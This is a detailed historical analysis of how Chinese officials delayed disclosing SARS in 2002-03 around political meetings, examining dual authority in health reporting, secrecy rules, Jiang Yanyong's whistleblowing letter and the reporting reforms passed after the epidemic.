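# Delayed disclosure of SARS and early COVID-19 around Chinese political meetings, and what it suggests about reporting AI failures

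## China's political meetings and its chain for reporting outbreaks

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) and COVID-19 are respiratory diseases caused by related coronaviruses, and both first appeared in China. SARS emerged in the southern province of Guangdong in November 2002. It infected more than 5,300 people in the country and killed 349, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004), the record of a US scientific workshop. COVID-19 emerged in December 2019 in Wuhan, the capital of the central province of Hubei, and became a pandemic. In both outbreaks, officials knew of an unusual pneumonia for weeks before they told the public how serious it was. These delays overlapped with political meetings, including the national legislature's session in March 2003 and the city and provincial sessions of January 2020.

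Some scholars think the meetings helped cause the silence. Whether they are right matters for AI too, because a Chinese laboratory or ministry with a dangerous AI failure to report would work under the same political calendar, and its staff would also depend on superiors for their careers.

### The political calendar

The "two sessions" (*lianghui*) are the yearly meetings of a people's congress, which is a legislature, and its accompanying political advisory body. At the national level, these are the National People's Congress (NPC), with roughly 2,900 delegates, and the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, with about 2,170. Both meet in Beijing in early March. According to Thomas and Tsering's primer for the Asia Society, the main event is the premier's Government Work Report, which reviews the past year and sets targets for the next. Delegates discuss the report but rarely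 make significant changes. For the rest of the year, the NPC's Standing Committee, which had about 160 members according to Caixin Global (2018), runs the legislature and passes laws.

Provinces, cities and counties hold their own versions of the national sessions. Li, Wang and Snape (2020) note in *China's Provincial "Two Sessions" and COVID-19* that each of China's five levels of government, down to the township, has a people's congress. The governor delivers a work report to the provincial congress, which approves it along with the budget and the development plan. Provincial sessions usually fall in January and early February, six or seven weeks before the national ones, though some counties meet later. In 2020 Wuhan held its sessions from 6 to 10 January, and Hubei held its provincial sessions in Wuhan from 11 to 17 January. The epidemic delayed the national session from March to late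 May.

Meetings at one level or another therefore take up much of the time between early January and mid-March, which is also the season for respiratory infections. A new pneumonia that starts spreading in early winter will probably coincide with a political meeting by chance, so the overlap is weak evidence that the meetings delayed disclosure.

The Communist Party holds its own national congress every five years, normally in the autumn, to choose its leaders. The following March, a newly elected NPC begins its own five-year term and votes in a new government. The SARS outbreak came partway through such a transition. The Party had chosen new leaders in November 2002, and the March 2003 NPC session was to install the new government. The January 2020 meetings were ordinary yearly sessions of one city and one province, so less was at stake than in 2003, and for less senior people.

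Officials treat the days around a major meeting as politically sensitive, and they are under extra pressure then to prevent disorder and bad news. The best-documented sign is their handling of petitioners, people who take complaints about their local government to higher offices. Before the March 2025 sessions, petitioners told Radio Free Asia that police had raided their lodgings in Beijing and that their local governments had sent "interceptors" to take them home before the complaints could reach anyone senior (*Beijing police detain petitioners ahead of annual parliament*, 2025). One woman in Wuhan said that police had telephoned to tell her not to travel. These are individual accounts from people who gave only a surname, but they come from several provinces and are consistent. Petitioners choose these weeks because they expect a complaint to have more effect then, and local leaders seem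 to expect the same. A petitioner quoted in Radio Free Asia's *China starts detaining petitioners ahead of regional congresses* said that the season of provincial and municipal congresses is sensitive in the same way.

On 3 March 2012, the Party's Central Propaganda Department issued an order more relevant to epidemics. It barred the media from investigating or reporting on any "sudden incidents" during the two sessions, according to a translation by China Digital Times, a site that collects leaked censorship instructions. The Chinese term, *tufa shijian*, also appears in the title of China's 2007 Emergency Response Law, which covers disease outbreaks. But the order applied to journalists, so it would have kept an outbreak out of the newspapers without stopping a hospital from reporting it to the health authorities.

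### Dual authority

A local health department answers to both the health department one level above it and the government of its own city or province. The chain of health departments ends at the national ministry, which was the Ministry of Health in 2003 and has been the National Health Commission (NHC) since 2018. In practice, answering to the local government means answering to the local Party secretary, who outranks the mayor or governor.

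Local leaders have more power over a health bureau than the health ministry does. Lv, Luo and Duckett (2021), in *Centralization vs. Decentralization in COVID-19 Responses*, explain that local leaders give binding orders and that an official's career depends on carrying them out, while the ministry's professional instructions are not binding. When the two conflict, officials normally follow the local leader. During SARS, according to the Institute of Medicine volume, territorial governments such as Beijing and Guangdong also decided the size, personnel and funding of their own health bureaus. The ministry's policy documents were treated as guidance, and their effect depended on whether those governments cooperated.

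Political scientists call the wider pattern "fragmented authoritarianism". *What Can the Research on Chinese Bureaucracy Do for Organization Theory?* (Zhou and Sui, 2025) quotes Kenneth Lieberthal's definition, in which authority "below the very peak of the Chinese political system is fragmented and disjointed". The centre is strong when it intervenes, but below it ministries and provinces bargain, and a ministry often cannot make a province do anything. China's leaders have tolerated this partly because they credit local autonomy with much of the country's economic growth.

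Scholars developed the model in the late 1980s, and it may be out of date. Xi Jinping, who took power in 2012, has shifted decisions towards the Party centre. Lim (2021), in *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?*, tested the model on one of Xi's signature policies, the merging of military and civilian industry. Xi chairs the commission in charge of it, yet the agencies involved still appeared to have different aims, and Lim declined to call the model obsolete. A commentary from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, *Beyond Fragmentation*, argues that the model no longer fits foreign policy, where leaders set broad goals and leave agencies to carry them out within unwritten limits.

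Tighter central control does not necessarily produce better information. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Local Policymakers' Strategic Adaptation to Political Centralization* (2024), as penalties for non-compliance have grown, local officials have turned from solving problems to documenting that they followed procedure. In public health, local governments still seemed largely able to disregard central officials in January 2020, when Wuhan went ahead with mass gatherings that the head of the National Health Commission (NHC) had reportedly advised it to restrict.

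### Where a report can stop

In simplified form, news of an unfamiliar pneumonia travels towards Beijing like this:

doctor → hospital → local disease-control centre → local health department → local government → ministry

In practice, reports travel by more than one route. A health department reports both to the health department above it and to the government at its own level, and since 2004 hospitals have also had an online system for reporting cases directly to the national level. But at every step, someone can withhold the information.

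A doctor may see only one patient and so miss the cluster. A doctor who notices it has no direct access to the online reporting system. A designated office in the hospital files the report, and the hospital's managers can tell that office to wait. The local disease-control centre investigates cases, but like the national centre, China CDC, it is a technical body. Lv and colleagues stress that China CDC has no administrative authority over its local branches or over hospitals, so it cannot make them report.

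Dual authority matters most at the next link, the local health department. The department may have good evidence of an outbreak, but if the city's leaders order it to keep the outbreak quiet, it has to obey. The local government is legally responsible for every health emergency below the highest of four grades, and that includes deciding whether to warn the public. The ministry, the last link, can send experts and give advice, but it does not make the decisions unless the emergency reaches the top grade, and the quality of its advice depends on what the lower levels have reported.

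Local officials hold news back mostly because of how they are promoted. Superiors score them against weighted targets, and economic growth and social stability count for most. Stability comes first, since a street protest during an important political event can end a career. Some targets carry what officials call a "one-item veto", which means that a leader who misses that target gets no credit for anything else. An early outbreak report is certain to bring alarm, lost trade and awkward questions from above. If the outbreak is then contained, nobody sees the benefit, because the epidemic never happens. Researchers disagree about whether measured performance or personal patronage decides promotions, as Zhou and Sui discuss, but the incentive to hold news back is much the same either way, because the person who decides is also the one who would receive the bad news.

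Researchers can rarely observe how much news gets lost this way, but *Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen, 2018) draws on leaked emails from one prefecture's propaganda department. The emails contained 643 internal reports from 2012 to 2014, covering 3,423 complaints that citizens had posted online, so the researchers could compare what the department knew with what it told the province. About 28 percent of the complaints concerned government wrongdoing. The department reported only 31 percent of those to the province, according to Stanford News' *Stanford study offers a glimpse into shortcomings in China's anti-corruption drive* (2018). Officials mostly omitted information rather than falsifying it, and omissions are harder to detect and punish.

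This evidence comes from one prefecture and concerns corruption rather than disease. The same officials were more willing to pass on complaints about pollution or schools, which blamed nobody in particular. A new outbreak is probably more like pollution at first. It becomes more like corruption once officials have withheld the news for a while, because reporting it then also exposes the delay. If so, the pressure to conceal should grow with time, which makes the first few days very important.

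National leaders know that bad news reaches them late through the formal reporting chain, and they have created other ways to get it. The Los Angeles Times' *Rosy Reports From Underlings Leave Chinese Leaders in the Dark*, written the year after SARS, describes two of them. *Neican* are restricted bulletins that carry what the Party considers too sensitive for the public, and leaders also send private emissaries to check local claims. Beijing may therefore have known about an outbreak even when the formal reports left it out.

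### The four steps of disclosure

"Disclosure" covers several different acts, and it helps to separate four of them.

| Step | Who has to act | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the problem | Doctors, laboratories, disease-control centres | Scattered cases; no test for a new disease |
| Reporting it upward | Hospitals, local health departments, local governments | Orders from local leaders; fear for careers |
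| Warning the public | Local governments or the ministry | Fear of panic, protest or economic loss; secrecy rules, as in 2003 |
| Notifying other countries | The national government, through the World Health Organization (WHO) | Doubt about the facts; concern for trade and reputation |

Different people control each step and have different things to lose, so one step can succeed while the next fails. The steps also don't always happen in this order. The Ministry of Health informed WHO about the Guangdong outbreak around 7 February 2003, about four days before provincial officials held their first press conferences on it. Public-health planners already set separate time limits for some of these steps. The target in the 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 Digital Toolkit* allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the responsible authority and seven days to complete the early response.

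*Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) collected dates for 347 outbreaks around the world. The median time from an outbreak's start was 20 days to discovery, 32 to the first public communication and 49 to a WHO report. In the least democratic quarter of countries, the median was 10 days to discovery and 32.5 to public communication, compared with 17 and 23 in the most democratic quarter. That looks like quick detection followed by slow disclosure, which one might expect of a state with capable doctors and nervous officials. I would not rely on it heavily, because the margins of error overlap and the study found no clear overall trend with democracy. The study also did not measure reporting upward inside a government, which is the step that dual authority disrupts.

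The same data suggest that a reform can speed up one step without speeding up another. After new international rules took effect in June 2007, the daily rate at which countries discovered outbreaks was 84 percent higher than before, but the speed of public communication did not change significantly. Even the improvement in discovery may not be due to the rules, since it looks larger if the data are split at 2005, two years before the rules applied.

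Those rules, the International Health Regulations (2005), did change what China had to report. The old version required governments to notify WHO only of cholera, plague and yellow fever, so it did not cover SARS in early 2003. Since 15 June 2007, according to WHO's *Notification and other reporting requirements under the IHR (2005)*, governments have had to report any event that may constitute an international public health emergency. A government has 24 hours to notify WHO after assessing the event, so the 24 hours do not begin while local officials are still keeping the cases to themselves.

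## SARS in Guangdong and Beijing, November 2002 to April 2003

China's infectious-disease law of 1989 listed the diseases that local officials had to report. When SARS appeared, the list did not include "atypical pneumonia", the name doctors first gave to it, so an official who kept quiet about it was not breaking that law, according to the Institute of Medicine volume. The law also did not require provincial governments to publicise an epidemic until the Ministry of Health had authorised them to, so an outbreak would stay undisclosed unless someone senior decided otherwise.

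### The unopened report

WHO's chronology of the epidemic (2003) dates the first known case to 16 November 2002 in Foshan, a city near Guangdong's capital, Guangzhou. Cases followed in Heyuan and Zhongshan, also in Guangdong, and by mid-December health workers had noticed the strange pneumonia. A team of experts went to Heyuan on 2 January 2003 and diagnosed a viral infection. A doctor in Guangzhou who was treating a patient from Heyuan reported the disease to the local anti-epidemic station, the forerunner of a disease-control centre. The news then seems to have reached the ministry fairly quickly, because its first experts arrived in Guangzhou on 20 January. Guangdong's new provincial government took office that same day and ordered an investigation almost at once, so the handover did not stop the inquiry, though it may have been a distraction in the weeks before.

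In the first days of January 2003, rumours of a "mystery epidemic" set off panic buying of antibiotics in Heyuan. Local newspapers covered the panic but gave most of their space to official denials, according to *Information Control and Self-Censorship in the PRC and the Spread of SARS* (2003), a paper from the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US government body that monitors human rights in China. A headline of 9 January called the unknown virus a rumour. The experts had already diagnosed a virus when officials told reporters that there was no epidemic and that changes in the weather had weakened people's immune systems.

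Experts from the ministry and the province then went to Zhongshan and wrote a report on the disease. On 27 January they sent it to the provincial health bureau and presumably to the ministry as well. It was marked "top secret", so only the province's most senior health officials could open it, and for three days none of them was available. Once an authorised official had read it, the bureau sent a bulletin to hospitals across Guangdong. By then most health workers had gone on holiday for the Chinese New Year, so the bulletin alerted few of them.

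The only source for this story is an article by John Pomfret, the Washington Post's China correspondent, who heard it from medical informants. Both the Institute of Medicine volume and ChinaFile's *How the Chinese Spread SARS* take it from that article. The story is plausible, but the three days were a small part of the 87 between the first known case and provincial officials' announcement of the outbreak.

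The classification probably did more harm by keeping the report inside Guangdong. The province's health officials could not discuss it with colleagues in other provinces or in neighbouring Hong Kong. The ministry told other provinces in early February that Guangdong had an outbreak, but China CDC did not send hospitals nationwide advice on preventing its spread until 3 April. A hospital in Inner Mongolia, in the far north, admitted that region's first SARS patient around 20 March, and its doctors took about two weeks to diagnose the disease correctly.

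Even an open report would have been a weak warning, because the experts did not mention signs that the disease was highly contagious or call for strict precautions. By the end of February, nearly half of Guangzhou's 900 patients were health workers. Nobody yet knew what caused the disease or how it spread. On 18 February, after examining just two samples, China CDC's chief virologist wrongly announced that the cause was chlamydia, a type of bacterium. Bureaucratic rules made such mistakes more likely. Only China CDC could legally hold samples of the virus, so researchers from other institutes travelled to Guangdong repeatedly and returned without any. Even China CDC had to negotiate with local disease-control centres for samples.

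### Epidemics as state secrets

The "top secret" marking reflected a standing policy. According to ChinaFile, on 23 January 1996 the health ministry and the state secrecy bureau jointly classified "highest level infectious diseases" as "highly secret" from the first occurrence until the day of the official announcement. The Institute of Medicine volume describes a broader rule that kept any infectious disease secret until the ministry, or a body it had authorised, announced it. The Congressional Research Service's *SARS, Avian Flu, and Other Challenges*, a 2004 briefing for the US Congress, notes that the text of the 1996 rule did not appear to be available, which may explain why the descriptions differ. Under either version, a new epidemic could remain secret without anyone deciding to hide it.

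The rule also put doctors and journalists at risk. Disclosing a state secret, even through negligence, was a crime in China. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China cites the case of Wan Yanhai, whom the authorities detained in August 2002 for disclosing a government report on the spread of AIDS through contaminated blood in Henan province. They released Wan almost a month later, after an international outcry and a signed confession to revealing state secrets. The commission thinks people in Guangdong who knew about the new pneumonia probably kept quiet with this case in mind. It offers no testimony from them, but the case was only a few months old and also concerned the spread of a disease.

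Secrecy law cannot be the whole explanation, because the ministry could have lifted the secrecy at any time after its experts reported. The Institute of Medicine volume also cites evidence that Guangdong's government considered how an announcement would affect the local economy.

### Twelve days of news

Before any official had spoken publicly about the outbreak, a text message reading "There is a fatal flu in Guangzhou" began to spread through the city around noon on 8 February. According to Zeitlin's *SARS and the Chinese Media*, the newspaper Southern Weekend reported that people forwarded it 40 million times that day, 41 million the next and 45 million on 10 February. By the evening of 8 February, people on local websites were writing about bird flu and anthrax.

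On 10 February local media carried a circular that acknowledged the disease and advised people to ventilate rooms, wash their hands and disinfect the air with vinegar fumes. Shoppers emptied pharmacies of antibiotics, and some cities ran out of vinegar. The next day, provincial health officials held the first press conferences. They reported 305 cases and five deaths, and admitted that they had no effective drugs. The head of the provincial health department said that "it was fine not to tell the public" because the law had not required disclosure, which was a fair reading of the 1989 law.

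On the day of the announcement, Guangzhou's city government declared that the illness was "comprehensively" under control, and the state news agency Xinhua repeated the claim on 12 February. Residents calmed down but also stopped taking precautions.

Accounts differ on how much the press could print that month. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Freedom of the Press and the 2002-2003 SARS Outbreak* holds that the authorities did not begin to allow reporting until the disease was killing people in Hong Kong. The Institute of Medicine volume has the news media informing the public from 11 February. Zeitlin, a former Associated Press correspondent who had been teaching journalism in Guangzhou, gives a dated sequence that resolves most of the disagreement:

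| Date in 2003 | What the press could do |
|---|---|
| January to 10 February | Guangdong's papers carry denials; the province's Party secretary bans reporting on the disease |
| 11 to 22 February | Guangdong's papers report the outbreak, and some question how the government has handled it |
| 23 February | The provincial propaganda bureau restores the ban and keeps it for more than a month |
| 5 March | The NPC session opens, and the central government bans all negative news |
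| 15 March | The central propaganda authorities order the media not to report WHO's global warning |
| 20 April | The leadership allows open coverage |

Coverage was thus relatively open for about twelve days, mostly in one province. One Guangdong weekly gave the outbreak eight pages. In Beijing, the business magazine Caijing ran a section on SARS on 20 February, but the journalist Philip Cunningham recalled in Nieman Reports that the capital's readers and viewers mostly got human-interest stories about panicking southerners. The commission's claim holds fairly well for the national media but is too strong for Guangdong.

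The press coverage seems to have resulted from a split among leaders. Zeitlin, drawing on the Washington Post's sources, reports that Zhang Dejiang, Guangdong's Party secretary, wanted to keep the ban. The governor, Huang Huahua, let the Guangzhou Daily publish the figures on 11 February. Hu Jintao, who had become the Party's leader in November, then reportedly ordered that Guangdong's media be allowed to cover the disease. Zhang was loyal to Hu's predecessor, Jiang Zemin, and Huang was an ally of Hu. The sources were anonymous editors and officials with reasons to take sides, so the factional details are uncertain. The dates of the bans are better established, since the Institute of Medicine volume also gives 23 February.

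Zhang's propaganda bureau restored the ban after the coverage turned critical, ten days before the NPC session opened. Zeitlin attributes the decision to fear for "stability". On 6 March, the day after the session began, the Guangzhou newspaper Nan Fang Metropolitan News contradicted the official line that the disease was under control. Zhang forced the paper to withdraw its reporter from Beijing and threatened to close it.

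The first two of the four steps of disclosure worked tolerably well in Guangdong. Doctors noticed the disease within about a month, and the ministry had experts there about five weeks later. But the ministry and the provincial Party leadership failed to warn the public. The ministry did not make the announcement that would have ended the secrecy, and the Party leadership kept the outbreak out of the newspapers. Text messages then forced a partial announcement, which officials weakened by calling the outbreak contained.

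Sources disagree on when China first notified WHO. The Institute of Medicine volume gives about 7 February, but WHO's chronology records the ministry's first report as arriving on 11 February, the day of the press conferences. WHO's record of what it received is probably more reliable, and if it is correct, China did not tell WHO before it told the public. On 12 February the ministry added that the outbreak had affected six municipalities and that tests for influenza viruses were negative.

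By then the virus was about to leave the country. A doctor who had caught it in Guangdong infected other guests on the ninth floor of the Metropole Hotel in Hong Kong, and the virus spread abroad from there. WHO's *Summary of probable SARS cases* (2015) gives 23 February as the date Canada's first probable case fell ill. Guangdong's propaganda bureau restored its ban the same day.

### Beijing during the NPC session

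On 2 March the 301 Hospital in Beijing, one of the army's best, admitted the first SARS patient in northern China. Most of what outsiders know about the following days comes from Jiang Yanyong, a 71-year-old surgeon who had largely retired from the hospital. *Beijing's SARS Attack* (TIME, 2003) includes translated excerpts from his signed statement.

Around the time the two sessions began, Jiang wrote, the 301 Hospital admitted an old man, who was probably the same patient. Doctors suspected SARS and sent him to the 302 Hospital, the army's hospital for infectious diseases. The staff there had no experience with the disease, and ten doctors and nurses caught it while treating him. He died two days after he arrived, and his wife died soon after being admitted. Ministry of Health officials called a meeting of hospital leaders only after these deaths. They told the leaders that Beijing had cases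 but forbade them to publicise what they had learned, "in order to ensure stability" as the sessions got under way.

This order is the most direct evidence from 2003 that officials suppressed a warning because of a political meeting. Jiang's account of it is second-hand, since he said he had learned of it from colleagues. Some later retellings, including *Doctor who exposed the size of the 2003 SARS outbreak dies* (Feng, 2023), say Jiang was among those officials briefed, but his statement is closer to the event. A physician at another Beijing-area hospital confirmed the order to TIME. The testimony establishes the reason officials gave, but not whether they would have spoken up in a month without a session. The session ended in mid-March, and officials stayed silent for about another month.

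The officials at that meeting warned the hospitals about a dangerous disease, but the warning was of limited value because hospital leaders could not pass it on. As patient numbers grew, Beijing's major hospitals took few measures against cross-infection.

Nobody had a complete count of the cases. Of Beijing's 175 hospitals, 16 belonged to the army, which ran its own health system. These 16 took in many SARS patients and withheld their figures from the ministry until mid-April. The city government believed it could cope and refused the ministry's help. According to the Institute of Medicine volume, the city also hid the scale of the outbreak from the Party's central leadership for fear of disturbing the NPC session. The volume describes an epidemic already "raging" in Beijing by 1 March but dates the first northern patient to 2 March, so the outbreak more probably grew during the session.

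### WHO at the door

WHO issued a global alert on 12 March, after outbreaks in Vietnam and Hong Kong. On 15 March it issued an emergency travel advisory that named the disease SARS and called it a global health threat. China still told WHO very little. According to the Jamestown Foundation, as of 23 March it had shared no biological samples, test results or treatment details, and had not joined the network of clinicians from ten countries who held daily teleconferences through WHO.

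A team of WHO experts reached Beijing in late March at the ministry's invitation. The authorities did not let them travel to Guangdong until 2 April, at least eight days after they arrived, or enter Beijing's military hospitals until 9 April. Officials were also slow to admit that the disease had left Guangdong, and on 18 March they said it had not spread to other parts of China. Accounts of the following week conflict. Cunningham quotes the ministry as saying on 25 March that it had not found a single case in Beijing, but according to the Institute of Medicine volume, the government acknowledged that day that SARS had spread beyond Guangdong. The Congressional Research Service dates the admission to 27 March, when officials reported more than 800 cases and 34 deaths, three of them in Beijing.

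On 2 April Wen Jiabao, the new premier, led a meeting of China's cabinet, the State Council, to discuss SARS. After a briefing from the health ministry, the council declared that the disease had "already been brought under effective control". The same day, WHO advised travellers to avoid Hong Kong and Guangdong, the first such advice in its 55-year history. On 3 April the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, told a press conference that Beijing had 12 cases and three deaths. According to Michigan Public (2023), he said all 12 patients had caught the disease elsewhere. Three days later Wen publicly welcomed foreign tourists.

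### Jiang Yanyong's letter

Jiang saw Zhang's statement on television. "I couldn't believe what I was hearing," he wrote. That same day he telephoned colleagues at the 309 Hospital, the army's main SARS hospital, who called the statement outrageous. They said their hospital alone had admitted 60 SARS patients, five times as many as Zhang had announced for all of Beijing, and that seven of them had died. The next day the doctors and nurses at the 301 Hospital were furious too.

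Jiang first sent these figures to two television stations, but neither followed them up. Susan Jakes, a Time reporter in Beijing, then obtained the statement, and Time published it online on 8 April. A duty officer at the 309 Hospital told the magazine that he "wasn't clear about this matter". By the next day Jiang had added more hospitals, and press totals varied. PBS NewsHour's *China Accused of Concealing Extent of SARS Spread* (2003) gives 106 cases, while Fewsmith's *China's Response to SARS* gives at least 120 across three military hospitals. Both figures were several times the official one. On 9 April a vice-minister, Ma Xiaowei, announced 22 cases and said, "Today, the numbers I report are correct."

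The table sets out how the figures for Beijing changed.

| Date in April 2003 | Who gave the figure | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Zhang Wenkang, health minister | 12 | 3 |
| 8 | China Daily, an official newspaper | 19 | 4 |
| 8 | Jiang Yanyong, for the 309 Hospital alone | 60 | 7 |
| 9 | Ma Xiaowei, vice-minister of health | 22 | 4 |
| 16 | A WHO expert's estimate | 100 to 200 | not given |
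| Mid-April | Official count | 37 | 4 |
| 20 | Gao Qiang, vice-minister of health | 339, plus 402 suspected | 18 |

Jiang's letter named particular hospitals, and WHO experts followed up his allegations. Some hospitals then hid patients. Before one inspection, the China-Japan Friendship Hospital loaded 31 patients into ambulances and had them driven around the city, according to TIME's *Tale Of Two Countries*. The hospital then told the WHO experts that it had only two suspected cases. TIME's *Regional Affair* reports that the 31 were hospital staff who had caught SARS from patients. Doctors told the Washington Post that the authorities had moved more than 70 patients out of hospitals that same week, on orders from the city government. These reports suggest that the hospitals were following instructions from above rather than panicking on their own.

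Current and former health professionals told Time that doctors had orders to use stricter criteria for diagnosing SARS than any other country. Such criteria also kept the numbers low, by leaving sick people out of the total without anyone having to falsify a record. On 16 April, WHO's investigators said publicly that the international community did not trust Beijing's figures, and noted that these left out suspected cases and patients in military hospitals. The 402 suspected cases that officials disclosed on 20 April suggest how many people the strict criteria had excluded.

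### The dismissals of 20 April

China's top leaders had begun to lose patience before the letter appeared. Wen talked about the military's failure to report its cases while visiting China CDC on 7 April, according to Pomfret's reporting, which Fewsmith cites. On 13 April Wen told a national meeting that the epidemic was "under effective control" but the situation was "extremely grave". On 17 April Hu Jintao chaired a meeting of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest decision-making body, which warned officials against delaying or covering up reports. Meanwhile an inspection team of several hundred people, under Gao Qiang, was going from hospital to hospital in Beijing to register patients.

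On Sunday 20 April Gao announced the result at a televised press conference. Beijing had 339 confirmed cases, about nine times the 37 reported earlier that week. The national total rose from 1,512 to 1,807, and almost all of the increase came from Beijing, as China Brief's *SARS Crisis* notes. Officials had told foreign reporters that morning that Zhang Wenkang and Beijing's mayor, Meng Xuenong, would speak, but neither came. Less than an hour after the press conference ended, Xinhua reported that the Party had removed both men from their Party posts, which in China ends a government career. Two days earlier, Xinhua had named them as deputy heads of a new SARS task force. Fewsmith concludes that the leadership must have decided to dismiss them at the last minute.

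Gao denied a cover-up, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Admits SARS Outbreak Far Worse, Fires 2 Key Officials*. He said that doctors had only recently confirmed many of the suspected cases and that Beijing's hospitals, which answered to different authorities, had not shared their statistics. Some of this is surely true, since fragmented control over hospitals had produced several partial counts and suspected cases do turn into confirmed ones. But the ministry had earlier insisted that its figures were complete and included the 16 military hospitals. Poor coordination also doesn't explain why hospital staff put patients into ambulances.

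Some of those responsible were more powerful than Zhang and Meng. Fewsmith thinks that Zhang, a former military doctor, knew what was happening in the army's hospitals but could not control it. Meng had limited influence over the health ministry and his own city's bureaucracy. Liu Qi, who outranked Meng as Beijing's Party secretary, criticised himself in public but headed the new task force. The announcement of 20 April penalised no leader in Guangdong, where the secrecy had begun. By 8 May, at least 120 lesser officials had lost their jobs, according to Xinhua. Local officials could conclude that hiding an epidemic now put their jobs at risk, at least once foreigners had found out about it.

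In a profile of Jiang, Jakes gives the surgeon as much credit as anyone for stopping SARS. It is hard to say how much of the reversal was due to the letter, because Wen was already complaining about the military the day before it appeared. WHO's public distrust and the cost to trade and travel also weighed on the leadership. China Brief argues that leaders began to pay attention in late March mainly because foreign businesses were cancelling trips. The letter itself probably made the official figures impossible to defend, since it named hospitals and gave numbers that WHO could check.

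Reporting became more open after 20 April, within limits. According to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, Beijing police arrested someone that month for sending messages about an undiagnosed contagious disease in the city, and Xinhua dismissed two editors for publishing a document about SARS. Feng reports that Jiang was briefly a national hero but lived under state surveillance until he died at 91 in March 2023.

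### Who stopped the information in Beijing

In Beijing the failure began at an earlier step than in Guangdong. Detection was quick, since doctors at the 301 Hospital suspected SARS in their first patient. But the second step, reporting upward, failed because the army's hospitals withheld their figures from the ministry and the city withheld the scale of the outbreak from the Party's leaders. In March, ministry officials blocked the public warning by silencing the hospitals. Notification abroad also failed, because WHO received false totals and staff emptied wards before its inspectors saw them.

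The hardest part of the case to judge is how far the national leaders were deceived. One view is that subordinates misled them. The State Council based its claim of "effective control" on the ministry's briefing, and the ministry lacked the military's numbers. Ma Ling, a biographer of Hu and Wen, told the Los Angeles Times that SARS made the two leaders realise "they were getting information late". However, an official familiar with leadership briefings told Time that senior leaders must have known their assurances were false but were under "enormous" pressure to say that everything was under control. The Institute of Medicine volume assumes that Zhang had told the vice-premier in charge of health about the disease by February, though it has no record of this.

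The central propaganda authorities ordered the media to ignore WHO's warning of 15 March, so by the middle of March people at the centre knew that WHO regarded SARS as a global threat, and they chose to keep this from the Chinese public. They may still not have known how many patients were in Beijing's hospitals. The centre could have been concealing what it knew in the same month that others were deceiving it about the number of cases.

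Other governments handled new epidemics badly too. Gail Henderson, a medical sociologist, testified at the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's hearing *Dangerous Secrets* (2003). She objected to its title and argued that few governments, rich or poor, had been immediately forthcoming about the spread of HIV. Hong Kong had a free press, yet its government at first declined to declare an emergency and began quarantine measures on 1 April, more than three weeks after its first cases on 8 March. These comparisons make the confusion of January and February easier to excuse, but they do much less to excuse Beijing's conduct in April, when officials were giving out figures that staff in their own hospitals knew were wrong.

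### The toll

WHO's final count for mainland China was 5,327 probable cases and 349 deaths. Health workers made up 1,002 of the cases, or 19 percent. Secrecy can explain only part of that, because in Canada, where doctors could speak freely, health workers made up 43 percent of 251 cases. The last patient in mainland China fell ill on 3 June, about six weeks after the dismissals. That rapid decline suggests that isolation and quarantine would have saved many lives if the authorities had begun them in February or March, though nobody can say how many. Worldwide, 29 countries reported 8,098 probable cases and 774 deaths.

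## The disease-reporting system built after SARS

The State Council issued new rules on reporting outbreaks before the last SARS patient in mainland China fell ill in June 2003. The rules took 20 days to draft and pass, according to CCTV's *Regulation on public health emergencies welcomed* (2003), so work on them began around the time of the April dismissals. Over the next five years, China also revised its infectious-disease law, connected its hospitals to a national online database and added software to search it for outbreaks.

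### Deadlines and penalties

The State Council's *Regulation on Responses to Public Health Emergencies* (2011), an amended text of the May 2003 rules, sets deadlines for reporting outbreaks. A hospital that finds an outbreak, or a group of people with an unexplained illness, has two hours to tell the county health department. The department then has two hours to tell the county government, and must tell the health department above it and the national ministry at the same time. The ministry should therefore know within four hours. Governments also pass the report upward. The county has two hours to tell the city, the city has two hours to tell the province, and the province has one hour to tell the ministry. The report should reach the ministry within nine hours by that route.

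The 2003 Regulations do not allow officials to wait for certainty before they report. The rules cover outbreaks that "may" occur, and local authorities have to investigate while they report rather than beforehand. But the first deadline starts only when a hospital finds the problem, so a hospital that fails to recognise a cluster of cases, or says that it failed to, has not missed a deadline.

The heads of a local government or health department face demotion or removal if they conceal, delay or falsify a report, or prompt someone else to. If the disease spreads as a result, they face dismissal from public service and possibly prosecution. A hospital can lose its licence. Anyone may report a local government's failings to a higher one, which must investigate the complaint and reward people who provide useful information.

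These rules cover reports to the authorities, so they would have applied to the Beijing officials who hid the scale of the outbreak from the Party's leaders in March 2003. They probably would not have applied to the ministry officials who told hospital leaders not to publicise their cases, because those officials already knew about the cases and were stopping a public warning.

### Who may announce an outbreak

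The National People's Congress then revised the 1989 infectious-disease law. A draft submitted to its Standing Committee in April 2004 gave "top priority to prevention and early warning", according to China Daily's *Lawmakers reviews law on epidemic control* (2004). The committee passed the revision that August, and it took effect on 1 December. The table compares the gaps SARS exposed with the two sets of new rules, using the 2013 text of the Congress's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Prevention and Treatment of Infectious Diseases* (2013).

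| Gap in early 2003 | What changed | What stayed |
|---|---|---|
| "Atypical pneumonia" was not on the list of reportable diseases | SARS joined the list, and medical staff had to report any sudden outbreak of unknown cause | The ministry needed the State Council's approval to apply the strictest controls to a new disease |
| Guangdong's health officials could not discuss the outbreak with other provinces | Neighbouring provinces had to inform each other without delay | The 2004 law did not mention the rules that had made epidemics state secrets |
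| Army hospitals withheld their figures from the ministry | Army hospitals that treated the public had to report under the ministry's rules | The army still supervised disease control within its own ranks |
| Provinces needed the ministry's authorisation to announce an epidemic | Provinces could publish routine disease figures | Provinces still needed authorisation to announce an outbreak |

Under Article 38 of the 2004 law, once a disease "breaks out and prevails", the ministry is responsible for telling the public and may authorise a province to do so for its own area. The article gives cities no such role. Some accounts therefore overstate the change in the last row. *Public Health Crises In Comparison* (2021), a study of Chinese epidemic policy based partly on expert interviews, holds that provinces could now release epidemic information without the ministry's prior approval, which is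 true of regular bulletins but not of outbreak announcements.

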